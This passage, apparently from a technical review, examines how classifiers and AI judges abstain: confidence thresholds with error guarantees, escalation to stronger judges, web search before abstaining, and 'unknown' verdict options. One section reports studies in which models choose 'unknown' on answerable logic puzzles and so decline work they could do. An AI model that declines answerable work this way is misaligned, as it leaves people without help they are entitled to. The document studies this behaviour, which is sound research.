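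An earlier measure gives a classifier credit for the right answers it releases and the wrong answers it withholds. Classifier A scores 66% and classifier B 72%, because more of B's withheld answers were wrong. B's abstentions were easier to justify, but that doesn't make it the better classifier. Even if a human expert handled every withheld case perfectly, A would still make two errors and B four.

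The estimate requires test cases that are new to the classifier, and every kind of case must have some chance of getting an answer. An ordinary threshold violates the second requirement because the classifier always abstains below it. Its accuracy on those cases could be anything, so the auditor is left with the wide limits described for firearms examiners.

An auditor who doesn't know how likely the classifier is to answer has to estimate that probability from the data. Choe and colleagues combine this estimate with a prediction of how accurate the classifier is on each kind of case. In simulations, their 95% confidence intervals missed the true difference between two classifiers 5% of the time, as they should, when they used flexible models for the estimates, but every time when they used simple linear models.

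An auditor can avoid this difficulty by making the classifier answer a random sample of the cases it skipped, as suggested earlier for firearms examiners, because the auditor knows the sampling rate. The auditor can also use the sample to check whether the answers it withheld are worse for some groups, though a small group may need a larger sample.

### When it is acceptable to force an answer

Choe and colleagues want regulators to require vendors to reveal the answer the classifier withheld on an agreed share of abstentions. They acknowledge that revealing answers on randomly chosen abstentions conflicts with live use, since the classifier may be unfit for those cases. The conflict mostly disappears if the auditor sees the answer but nobody acts on it. For example, a hospital could store the classifier's reading of a scan, let a radiologist diagnose the patient without seeing it, and compare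 the two later.

Testing hidden answers is especially important when the system might have to act on them anyway. For example, a self-driving car may hand control to a driver who isn't paying attention. Choe and colleagues say a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot found 16 incidents in which the system handed over control in the last seconds before a crash. They argue that such handovers make a system's safety record look better than it is. Developers can safely test what the car would have done in a simulator.

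Acting on forced answers in live cases is harder to defend. Under Chow's rule, each one adds an expected loss of *p* − *c*, the chance of an error minus the loss from abstaining. If 20% of the hidden answers are wrong and *c* is 0.1, forcing 100 of them does as much harm as ten errors. That may be acceptable for sorting customer emails, where someone can correct a mistake the next day. It isn't acceptable for cancer scans, and a hospital can get the same information by storing the forced answers without acting on them.

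A human rater who pressed "unsure" after ten seconds has no stored answer to reveal. Giving a verdict takes more work, and the rater may either guess or think harder than before. The result shows the rater's accuracy under forced choice, which may be higher or lower than that of their first impression. The auditor should pick the sample only after the rater has abstained, because a rater who knows in advance which cases will require a verdict may treat them differently.

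## AI judges that pass on the cases they are unsure of

An AI judge can abstain like a classifier with a reject option, through a rule that withholds its verdict when its confidence is too low. The judge never chooses "unknown" itself. A withheld case can go to a stronger judge, a web search or a person. Recent methods try to limit the error rate of the released verdicts, but they offer no guarantee for withheld cases, and someone still has to decide what happens to those.

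### Confidence from simulated annotators

A confidence threshold works badly if the judge is nearly always confident. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) had GPT-4 pick the better of two chatbot answers and compared its picks with what most human annotators chose. GPT-4 agreed with them on 72% of pairs, but its confidence was off by an average of 22 percentage points. Asking it to state its confidence as a number was no better.

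Their alternative has the judge imitate several people:

1. Collect five past choices from each of five human annotators.
2. Show the judge one annotator's choices and ask it to predict which answer in a new pair that person would prefer. Record the probability it gives each answer.
3. Do the same for the other four annotators and average the probabilities.
4. The answer with the higher average is the verdict, and that average is the confidence.

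With *N* simulated annotators, where *p*ⱼ is the probability that the judge gives an answer when imitating annotator *j*, this is

confidence = the larger, over the two answers, of (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *N*

Suppose the judge gives answer A probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.30. Its confidence in A is then the average, 0.68, although a single prompt might have produced 0.95.

This cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22 points to about 10 for chatbot answers, and from 20 to 4 for a set of summaries. When the researchers replaced the annotators' choices with random ones, the gap for chatbot answers was still 11 points, so most of the improvement seems to come from averaging over varied prompts and relatively little from imitating real people.

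### A threshold set with human labels

Jung and colleagues set the threshold using a few hundred pairs that people have already judged:

1. Choose *α*, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with the human majority, and *δ*, the acceptable chance of missing that target.
2. Start with a very strict threshold. Count the labeled pairs above it and the judge's disagreements with people on those pairs.
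3. Calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, using the same exact calculation as Geifman and El-Yaniv.
4. If the limit is no higher than *α*, relax the threshold slightly and repeat. At the first failure, stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

Geifman and El-Yaniv had to divide *δ* among all the thresholds they tried. Here the fixed order makes that unnecessary, because the procedure can end on a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes, and the chance of that is at most *δ*.

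The result is a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

P(judge agrees with the human majority, given that it releases a verdict) ≥ 1 − *α*

### Handing unsure cases to a stronger judge

Jung and colleagues then used three judges in sequence: the small model Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each judge gives a verdict on the pairs where its confidence is high enough and passes the rest to the next judge. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the system abstains.

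Each judge needs its own threshold, which the researchers set using only the labeled pairs that the earlier judges passed on. Each also gets a third of *δ*, which makes the test stricter. For example, if a judge disagrees with people on 5 of 100 pairs, the upper limit on its disagreement rate is about 9% when *δ* is 0.1 but about 11% when *δ* is 0.033. With a 10% target, the threshold would pass if the judge worked alone but fail if it were one of three.

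The table shows results on Chatbot Arena comparisons. The first four rows use one simulated annotator, and costs are relative to asking GPT-4 once about every pair.

| Judges | Target agreement | Actual agreement | Coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, no abstention | None | 77.8% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Three judges, ending with GPT-4 | 80% | 80.2% | 77.6% | 0.22 |
| Three weaker judges, without GPT-4 | 80% | 80.3% | 68.3% | 0.13 |
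| Three judges, ending with GPT-4 | 85% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 0.66 |
| The same, with five simulated annotators | 85% | 85.8% | 63.2% | 2.85 |

The three judges met their target in about 90% of 1,000 random splits of the data, as they should with *δ* = 0.1. Their higher agreement comes from skipping pairs, so it doesn't show that they judge better than GPT-4. When GPT-4 could also abstain using a simpler threshold with no safety margin, it covered 60.9% of pairs at the 85% target, compared with 63.2% for the three judges. The simpler threshold met the target in only 54% of splits.

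The main advantage of using several judges is lower cost, but the saving depends on the settings. With five simulated annotators, the system costs nearly three times as much as asking GPT-4 once, though less than asking it five times. These costs cover only calls to OpenAI's models, so they exclude running Mistral-7B and handling the pairs left without a judgment.

These judges are now old, but newer systems use the same design. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a cheap judge that accepts its own confident verdicts and passes the others to a stronger model. On 69 disputed items from a difficult test, human adjudicators sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with the cheap judge on one, so a stronger judge can help. But when judging prose without a reference answer, every AI judge tested had close to chance accuracy and was still confident, so escalation can't fix these errors because the judge doesn't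 pass on cases it is confident about.

### Judging each pair in both orders

AI judges often favor whichever answer comes first. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use this to measure uncertainty. The judge sees each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and reports its probability of preferring answer A each time. The average is

*p̄* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / 2

where *p*₁ is the probability when A comes first and *p*₂ the probability when A comes second. The uncertainty score is the entropy of this average:

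*s* = −[*p̄* ln *p̄* + (1 − *p̄*) ln(1 − *p̄*)]

It is zero when the judge is certain of one answer in both orders and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, when *p̄* is 0.5.

| A first (*p*₁) | A second (*p*₂) | Average | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The last two rows get the same score, so the score can't be used to tell a biased judge from a close pair. The averaged debate verdicts described earlier have the same limitation.

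SCOPE then accepts as many verdicts as it can while keeping the errors among the accepted calibration pairs within a budget:

errors ≤ *α* × (accepted pairs) − 1

With a 10% target and 200 accepted pairs, SCOPE's rule allows 19 errors, while the test used by Jung and colleagues would allow only 14 with a single judge and *δ* = 0.1. SCOPE's rule is looser because it is designed to limit the average error over many possible calibration sets. Jung and colleagues' test limits the error for the one set a developer has, with a 90% chance of success.

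Badshah and colleagues tested four judges on 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks, with half of the pairs for calibration. At a 10% target, coverage was as follows:

| Benchmark | Error rate without abstention | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 22–27% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 54% |
| RewardBench | 12–24% | 59% | 89% | 98% | 94% |
| Chatbot Arena | 20–25% | 43% | 47% | 55% | 58% |

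The average error rate among released verdicts was just under 10% in every case, but coverage was much lower on harder material. On JudgeBench, which tests reasoning, mathematics and coding, the 7B judge released 2% of its verdicts and the 14B judge 11%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons about safety, they released 14% and 20%. A developer who used these judges to oversee safety would need another way to judge at least four-fifths of the pairs.

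SCOPE also covered more of MT-Bench than *Trust or Escalate*, which covered 17% to 23% with the same four judges. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method because Badshah and colleagues counted the simulated annotators' votes, which allows only three levels of confidence, whereas Jung and colleagues average probabilities.

The two methods also differ in how solid their guarantees are. SCOPE can miss its target even when the calibration pairs and new pairs are exchangeable, as in a random split, although Badshah and colleagues present a proof that it can't. Suppose a judge is wrong on 15% of pairs and its uncertainty score is unrelated to its mistakes. Then 15% of the verdicts accepted at any threshold will be wrong, which is above a 10% target. But there is a 20% chance that the judge is right on all ten of the calibration pairs it is surest about, and in that case SCOPE will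 accept verdicts anyway. The proof wrongly treats a new pair as interchangeable with the calibration pairs after those pairs have determined the threshold.

This seems to matter little with 1,000 calibration pairs and a useful score, since average error rates stayed on target. But the error rate varied from split to split. With a specialized judge on MT-Bench, it averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%, though some of that variation is due to chance in the test data.

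### Searching the web before abstaining

A judge that is unsure because it lacks a fact may be able to look it up. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), Badshah, Emami and Sajjad had AI judges decide whether another model's answer to a factual question was right. The judge follows these steps:

1. It judges the answer from memory and releases the verdict if its uncertainty is below a first threshold.
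2. Otherwise, the system searches the web for the question and gives the judge the top three results.
3. The judge decides again and releases the new verdict if its uncertainty is below a second threshold. If not, it abstains.

The table shows coverage with a 20% error target, using the small model Qwen3-8B as the judge.

| Questions | Qwen3-8B's answers, memory only | With search | Llama 70B's answers, memory only | With search |
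|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 82% | 99% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 22% | 47% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 8% | 48% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 27% | 47% |

Without the search step, the judge would have skipped 93 of every 100 Natural Questions answers from Qwen3-8B. Searching let it judge 75 of those 93. Searching helped less with the stronger model's answers, and it made the judge less certain on 14% to 29% of questions, for example when sources disagreed.

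The search results may explain less of the improvement than these figures suggest. On HotpotQA, asking the judge to check its own verdict without new evidence raised coverage only from 5% to 7%. Giving it the search prompt with no results filled in raised coverage to 57%, compared with 74% with real results, so 52 of the 69 points gained came without any evidence. This may be because a judge with no supporting evidence tends to mark answers wrong, which is usually correct when the answering model is weak. Real results still added 17 points over the empty prompt on both HotpotQA and TriviaQA.

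Badshah and colleagues tried every combination of the two thresholds and kept the one with the highest coverage, which favors combinations that did well by chance. They note that their guarantee covers a fixed pair of thresholds, not one chosen this way. With a correction for this selection, coverage fell from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions. The correction is very cautious, and they think the coverage that could be guaranteed is much closer to the higher figures. Error rates did stay within the targets in their tests, including when they repeated the web searches for two of the datasets three months later.

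### What the guarantees leave out

All three methods depend on the new cases resembling the calibration cases. When Badshah and colleagues set SCOPE's threshold on RewardBench and used it on Chatbot Arena, the 32B judge's error rate was 20.3%, twice the target. It still accepted 98% of pairs, so a developer watching only the coverage would have missed the problem. Setting the threshold on a harder benchmark and using it on RewardBench had the opposite effect, with error rates of 4% to 7% and many needless abstentions.

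Smaller changes may do less damage. Jung and colleagues set thresholds using answers from some chatbots and tested them on answers from others. The thresholds still met the target more than 90% of the time, but coverage at the 85% target fell from 63% to 55%. SCOPE's experiments also left out pairs that people had rated as ties, which a live system would have to handle. On a dataset that included ties, GPT-4's agreement with people was only 63%, and the three-judge system covered 43% of pairs at an 80% target.

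The guarantees also treat the human labels as correct. Random mistakes in the labels make the judge look worse than it is, so the threshold becomes stricter. If 10% of labels are randomly wrong, even a perfect judge will appear to be wrong 10% of the time. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 10% of SCOPE's calibration labels, the 14B judge's coverage of MT-Bench fell from 51% to 14%, and its real error rate fell below 1%.

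Mistakes that people and the judge share are more dangerous. If both accept a fluent but false paragraph about immune cells, the judge's verdict counts as correct in the calibration. The judge can then meet a 95% agreement target while being wrong about such paragraphs nearly every time. In the web search experiments, the labels came from another language model, which compared each answer with a reference answer, so that model and the judge could also share errors.

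An average error rate can also hide a group that the judge handles badly, as Jones and colleagues found for classifiers. A judge that makes 100 errors in 1,000 verdicts meets a 10% error target even if 46 of those errors are on the 100 Swahili texts.

A limit on errors among released verdicts does not apply to the withheld ones. On MT-Bench, the 7B judge in the SCOPE experiments was wrong on about 26% of all pairs and 10% of those it accepted, so it must have been wrong on about 32% of the rest. About two-thirds of the withheld verdicts were still right, but if an operator released them too, the overall error rate would go back to 26%.

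### How hard the leftover cases are for people

Sending abstained cases to people works best if people can judge them. Jung and colleagues had three to five people compare the answers in each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs, and measured the share who sided with the majority. That share averaged 90% on pairs that the AI judges had decided and 81.5% on pairs they had skipped. The decided and skipped pairs didn't differ significantly in how similar their two answers were in length or wording.

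The lower figure is weak evidence of agreement, since three people tossing coins would average 75%. If exactly three people judged every pair, these results would mean that two random people agree on 80% of the decided pairs and only 63% of the skipped ones. One person's verdict on a skipped pair is therefore a poor guide to another's. These verdicts are preferences, however, and people may do much better on skipped cases that they can settle by running a program or checking a source.

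There is little direct evidence on what human review adds. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* describes flagging unresolved cases for human review, but its experiments left those cases out.

### What happens after an abstention

Suppose an AI judge checks chatbot replies for harmful content before users see them. An operator can do several things with a reply that has no verdict:

- **Send it to a person.** This can correct the judge's mistakes, but it is slow and expensive, and reviewers may find the reply just as hard to judge.
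- **Accept it by default.** Users get their replies at once, including the harmful ones. This also rewards a model for writing replies that confuse the judge, much as the payments in the debate experiment rewarded writers for leaving judges undecided.
- **Block it by default.** This stops harmful replies but also many harmless ones, and the users who lose most are those who ask about subjects the judge finds difficult.

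When the verdicts only feed into a score, the operator can also drop the case. Suppose model A wins 60% of the 85% of comparisons that receive a verdict. If it would have won 45% of the remaining 15%, its real win rate is about 58%. An analyst who knows nothing about those remaining comparisons can say only that the rate is between 51% and 66%. That is enough to conclude that A is ahead, but not to rank it against a third model with a win rate of 57%.

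### When there are more cases than reviewers

Suppose the judge has to check 10,000 chatbot replies a day and its coverage is 85%. It leaves 1,500 replies a day without a verdict, but the human reviewers can handle only 500. If the other 1,000 wait in a queue, the queue will hold 30,000 replies after 30 days, which is 60 days of work for the reviewers. Users won't wait two months for an answer, so holding the replies has the same effect as blocking them.

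The operator therefore needs a default even when it has reviewers. Suppose 20% of the 1,500 replies are harmful, the operator picks 500 of the 1,500 at random for review, and reviewers are right 80% of the time.

| What the operator does | Harmful replies released | Harmless replies blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Releases all 1,500 | 300 | 0 |
| Blocks all 1,500 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Reviews 500 and releases the rest | 220 | 80 |
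| Reviews 500 and blocks the rest | 20 | 880 |

The choice of default matters far more here than the reviewers do. Blocking the 1,000 replies that nobody reviews is better than releasing them if releasing a harmful reply is more than four times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Reviewers can do more good if the operator sends them the replies with the most at stake, such as advice on medicines, instead of a random third.

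Having several people judge each hard reply would make the verdicts more reliable, but with three reviewers per reply, the same staff could handle only about 167 a day.

The operator could also relax the threshold until coverage reaches 95%, so that the reviewers can keep up. This releases 1,000 more of the judge's verdicts, all with lower confidence than the original 8,500. If 5% of the original verdicts and 25% of the extra ones are wrong, the error rate rises to 7.1%. An operator who has promised an error rate of 5% therefore can't set the threshold to suit the number of reviewers, and needs more reviewers, a better judge or a default.

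Even at 95% coverage, reviewers have no spare capacity. If users start asking harder questions and coverage falls to 90%, the number of replies needing review doubles to 1,000 a day.

Reviewers who see only abstained cases will also never catch the judge's confident mistakes. At 85% coverage and a 5% error rate, the judge makes 425 of these a day, more than the 300 harmful replies among the abstentions. The operator could use 50 of the 500 daily reviews to check randomly chosen verdicts that the judge released. After 20 days, reviewers would have checked 1,000 verdicts, enough to estimate a 5% error rate to within about 1.4 points and to notice if it had doubled.

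## AI judges offered an "unknown" or "not enough evidence" verdict

A developer can add an answer such as "unknown" or "not enough evidence" to an AI judge's options, so that the judge decides when to abstain instead of having a threshold withhold its verdict. Some judges rarely choose this answer even when the evidence warrants it, while others choose it on questions they can answer. Which mistake is more common seems to depend on the task and on how the developer words the option.

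### A panel that was never unsure

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested AI judges as referees in a wargame, which has no answer key. A player proposes an action, states its odds of success and lists points for and against. The judge decides how hard the action is, and a 20-sided die determines whether it succeeds. In one example, the player claims a 60% chance and rolls a 10. The rulebook requires a 9 and adds 2 to the roll, so the action succeeds. Gemini 3.1 Pro required a 12 and added nothing, so the same roll failed.

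A panel of four models (Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6) ruled on 378 such actions, and the median of their odds decided each one. The judges could answer "not sure", and a confidence below 0.4 counted as abstaining. None of the 1,511 rulings fell below 0.4, with a lowest confidence of 0.56 and an average of 0.76.

The judges had reason for doubt. On 88% of the actions, the most and least generous judges gave odds at least 15 percentage points apart. When Opus 5 and Gemini each ruled alone on the same actions a second time, with the same freedom to set the difficulty, about 16% of Opus 5's outcomes and about 14% of Gemini's changed.

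But these judges were estimating odds, so an unsure judge could move its estimate toward 50% instead of abstaining. The game also has no right answers, so nobody can say which actions a judge should have skipped. The result is good evidence that judges can ignore a "not sure" option completely, but weaker evidence that these judges were overconfident.

Contrary to another of Epstein's expectations, disagreement within the panel did not mark the rulings most likely to change. The panel's outcome differed from the rulebook's on 9.1% of actions when the four judges were close together, 10.9% when they were moderately far apart and 10.5% when they were far apart. This is an imperfect test of stability, because the panel ruled only once on each action. Four judges who all think the rulebook is too strict will agree and still change the outcome. Running the panel twice would show whether wide disagreement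 predicts a different ruling the second time.

AI judges can also agree on a wrong verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that scores text against a rubric. When Jev was most confident but wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. A panel that abstained only when its members disagreed would issue nearly all of those wrong verdicts.

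### Firm verdicts on mixed evidence

Fact-checking allows a clearer test because some datasets label the claims on which a judge shouldn't take a side. Xu used 285 claims from one such dataset, AVeriTeC, with the evidence its annotators had collected. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. According to the dataset's labels, the evidence conflicted on 150 claims, was insufficient on 35 and either supported or refuted the other 100.

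One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, although it could have answered "conflicting".

| Judge | Took a side when evidence conflicted | Took a side when evidence was insufficient | Right when evidence pointed one way |
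|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three older models | 18.7% | 17.1% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 79% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 68% |

Mistral Small 4 took a side least often among the newer models, but it also labeled the evidence "conflicting" for 18% of the claims whose evidence pointed one way. A low score in the first column can therefore mean that a judge gives that verdict too readily.

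Two of the four judges often recognized the conflict when asked directly. In a new conversation, Xu gave each judge the same evidence and asked only whether it contained both support and refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both on 29 of the 44 conflicting claims where it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 28 of 45. On claims where they had correctly taken a side, they reported finding both only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. The other two models failed a check of whether the question worked for them, so their results don't count. The test shows that a judge could have noticed the conflict while reaching its verdict, but not whether it did.

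Combining judges' votes can hide a conflict that one of them reported. In 13 of the 27 cases where the older panel wrongly took a side and all three votes were usable, one judge declined to take a side and was outvoted. If the panel took a side only when no member answered "conflicting", it would wrongly take a side on 10% of the conflicting claims instead of 18.7%. But it would also be right on only 67 of the 100 one-sided claims instead of 78.

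All these rates depend on labels that may be unreliable. Xu had two people review 20 claims to check whether a judge should report a conflict or settle it. One reviewer judged three claims truly conflicting and the other judged two, with none in common. The full review never took place. Some verdicts counted as errors may therefore be reasonable readings of the evidence, such as treating the lung patients as a minor exception to a claim about people in general.

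### Why a confidence threshold misses these verdicts

A judge's confidence in "refuted" usually reflects how much stronger the evidence against a claim looks than the evidence for it. If nine good studies contradict a claim and one supports it for a particular group of patients, a judge can be very sure that the evidence against it is stronger. But if the correct verdict is "conflicting", both "refuted" and "supported" are wrong.

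The older panel's confidence averaged 0.933 when it correctly took a side and 0.902 when it took one on conflicting evidence. A threshold of 0.90 would block 12 of the 28 verdicts on conflicting evidence, but also 13 of the 78 correct ones. The panel's confidence was fairly well calibrated on the one-sided claims, so recalibrating it wouldn't solve the problem.

The probability that a model assigns to its verdict may be even less useful if the model explains its reasoning first, because the explanation has already settled the verdict by the time the model writes it. Xu examined 279 such responses from gpt-oss-120b and found that the probability of the chosen verdict was never below 0.99998. In all 57 cases where the model took a side on conflicting evidence, "conflicting" wasn't among the 20 most likely continuations.

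A separate check for conflicting evidence catches some of the cases that a confidence threshold misses. Xu had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the panel's three members, break each claim into parts and check whether the evidence on any part was mixed. It flagged 13 of the 28 conflicting claims on which the panel took a side, but also 21 of the 100 one-sided claims. Combining these checks with confidence ranked the panel members' mistakes better than confidence alone did. But when Xu used both to decide which verdicts to release, the improvement over a simple threshold was too small to distinguish from chance.

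Making the judge list the evidence on each side before its verdict had mixed results. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 18% of claims with conflicting evidence instead of 29%, which meant 17 fewer mistakes in this sample. But it falsely reported conflict on 20% of claims with one-sided evidence instead of 9%, which meant 11 more mistakes. gpt-oss-120b took a side on 39% of claims with conflicting evidence instead of 48%, with no increase in false reports of conflict. Mistral Small 4 showed no clear change.

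### How much the instructions matter

The prompt in these tests strongly encouraged judges to answer "conflicting". It described four situations that called for that verdict, told judges not to reduce a mixed case to "refuted", and gave three worked examples. Xu also tried a bare prompt that listed the four verdicts with a short definition of each.

| Judge | Took a side on conflicting claims, bare prompt | Detailed prompt | Increase in false reports of conflict, detailed prompt |
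|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63% | 29% | 9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64% | 30% | 3 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63% | 48% | 2 points |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59% | 21% | 15 points |

Xu is inconsistent about the last column and at one point says the detailed prompt reduced false reports, but the figures fit an increase better. GPT-5.6 Terra made false reports on 9% of one-sided claims with the detailed prompt, and its rate was 9 points lower with the bare prompt, which therefore produced none.

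An intermediate version kept the full definition of "conflicting" and the warning but dropped the list of situations and the examples. It worked about as well as the detailed prompt for GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, but the other two judges took a side much more often with it. A developer can't assume that a prompt tested on one judge will work on another.

Whether the detailed prompt is worth using depends on *c*, the cost of an abstention relative to an error. Suppose an answer of "conflicting" counts as an abstention. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the detailed prompt replaced 51 wrong verdicts with abstentions and added nine abstentions on one-sided claims. If the judge would have been right on those nine, the prompt prevents 51 errors at the price of 60 abstentions. It is then worth using if

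60 × *c* < 51

which means *c* below 0.85.

But conflicting claims made up more than half of this sample, while the development portion of AVeriTeC contains 38 conflicting claims and 427 one-sided ones. If the prompt affected each type of claim at the same rates there, it would prevent about 13 errors and add about 38 unnecessary abstentions, so it would be worth using only if *c* were below about 0.25. A developer who tested the prompt on a set with many conflicting claims could easily choose the wrong prompt for ordinary claims.

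### Models that choose "unknown" too often

The opposite problem appears in logic puzzles. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested three models on puzzles from FLD, an artificial set that needs up to 20 steps of reasoning, and FOLIO, which has shorter problems written in ordinary language. The models were given a set of facts and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion was true or false. Every question had an answer. The researchers then repeated the test with "Unknown" as a third option.

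| Puzzles | Model | Correct without "Unknown" | Correct with it | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |
| FLD | GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% |
| FLD | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| FOLIO | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% |
| FOLIO | GPT-5.4-nano | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% |
| FOLIO | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% |

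The researchers asked the models the questions they had answered "Unknown" again, this time without that option. The models got 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they knew some of the answers and guessed the rest at random, they would have known about 32% of them, because 0.32 + 0.68/2 = 0.66. So the models could answer roughly a third of the questions they had abstained on, and seem not to have known the answers to the rest.

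The models didn't abstain at random. Without the "Unknown" option, they got about 21% of all questions wrong. With it, they answered about two-thirds of the questions and got 9% of those wrong. The share of correct answers fell partly because the researchers counted every "Unknown" as a failure.

On average, forced answers to these questions were wrong 34% of the time, so abstaining on all of them is excessive only if *c*, the penalty for abstaining, is above 0.34. If a quick expert check makes *c* equal to 0.1, abstaining is better. The break-even point also varies between models and puzzles. In one combination, forced answers were right 83.4% of the time, so abstaining is better only when *c* is below about 0.17. For GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, they were right 52.5% of the time, which is close to guessing, so abstaining is better for almost any reasonable *c*.

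Ling and colleagues argue that an extra option triggers abstention regardless of its wording. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 percentage points. In one response, the model explained that it chose "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The exact word may matter little, but the model did work out a sensible purpose for a meaningless option.

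A simpler explanation for some of the abstentions is that the models judged "Unknown" to be the correct answer. In a logic puzzle, "unknown" can mean that the facts don't settle the conclusion, rather than that the model doesn't know. A model that fails to find a 15-step proof may wrongly conclude that no proof exists. This would explain why the models chose "Unknown" more often on longer puzzles, and why, when the researchers asked, they nearly always answered that the question was unanswerable rather than that they were incapable. The models recognized puzzles whose correct answer was "Unknown" fairly well, choosing it on 85% of those compared with 35% of the answerable ones.

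The effect was also specific to these puzzles. On ordinary multiple-choice questions with four answers, the models chose "Unknown" at most 7.4% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of only 1.2 points. Among the open Gemma models, further training to follow instructions greatly increased abstention in small models but hardly changed it in larger ones. In the puzzles, the models solved problems rather than judging someone else's answers, so the results show that an extra option can cause needless abstentions but not how often an AI judge would abstain needlessly.

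### Abstention that depends on what is missing

An AI judge can abstain on nearly every case of one kind and almost none of another. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had AI judges rate, from 1 to 10, answers to questions about images. They then removed or replaced the image or the question, and let three judges answer "N/A" if they couldn't give a rating. LLaVA-Critic-7B was trained specifically to judge.

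| Change | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-Critic-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image instead of the real one | 8.8% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| No question | 52.0% | 51.0% | 3.9% |
| Neither question nor image | 87.3% | 95.6% | 20.1% |
| Unrelated question | 0.0% | 22.6% | 18.6% |
| Unrelated image | 4.0% | 45.1% | 9.4% |
| Harmless changes to image or question | 0.0% | 0.0–0.5% | 0.0–0.5% |

A low abstention rate isn't always a mistake. GPT-5 mini never abstained when the question was unrelated to the answer, but it lowered its ratings almost to the minimum, which is reasonable because the answer doesn't address the question. With a black image, however, it rarely abstained and its remaining ratings fell on average by only 12% of the possible amount, so it mostly accepted descriptions of a picture it couldn't see.

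One of the benchmark's questions is whether a logistics building has brick or metal walls. The answer being judged is metal, and the reasons given are that warehouses usually have metal cladding and that the photo looks uniform. A judge can find this convincing without seeing the photo, so the missing photo may not seem like a reason to abstain.

GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL-8B both abstained far more often without a question than without a usable image. The instructions may have contributed to this gap, because they allowed "N/A" if the question or the answer was unclear, nonsensical or impossible to assess, but didn't mention a missing image. Nobody has tested whether adding "or if you can't see the relevant image" would narrow the gap.

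Across all the changes, the three judges abstained on 17%, 26% and 7% of cases. Lee and colleagues excluded these cases when they calculated the judges' reliability and found that the overall scores changed little. But a large share of the abstentions came from cases missing both the question and the image, so a developer who saw only the average would miss how rarely the judges noticed a missing image.

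In medicine, AI judges abstain less often than doctors do on questions that doctors find hard. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender et al., 2026) collected 19,000 answers that AI models gave to German medical exam questions. Ten physicians and nine AI judges could label each answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge it. The physicians abstained more on questions they considered difficult. Seven of the nine AI judges abstained on no more than 0.51% of answers, and two of the strongest never abstained.

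The AI judges may have had less need to abstain than the physicians because language models have no specialty. A neurologist, for example, has a clear reason to skip a question about children's medicine. The best AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, also agreed with the physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another (0.694 compared with 0.709, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

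But the comparison is least reliable on answers where a physician abstained. Philipp and colleagues used the physicians' majority verdict as the reference and ignored abstentions. Most questions had two initial raters, so if one abstained, the other's opinion could become the reference by itself. An AI judge's firm verdict may match that reference without anyone knowing whether it is right.

The abstention rates are also hard to compare because the studies defined abstention differently, and a judge could have a low rate under one definition and a high rate under another. Philipp and colleagues asked about lack of expertise, while Lee and colleagues asked about material that was impossible to assess. Rao and Callison-Burch combined "cannot assess" with "not applicable" and left abstentions out of their accuracy figures. They also tested a version of Jev without this option, which had to give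 a level even when a criterion didn't apply.

### Separate verdicts for separate reasons

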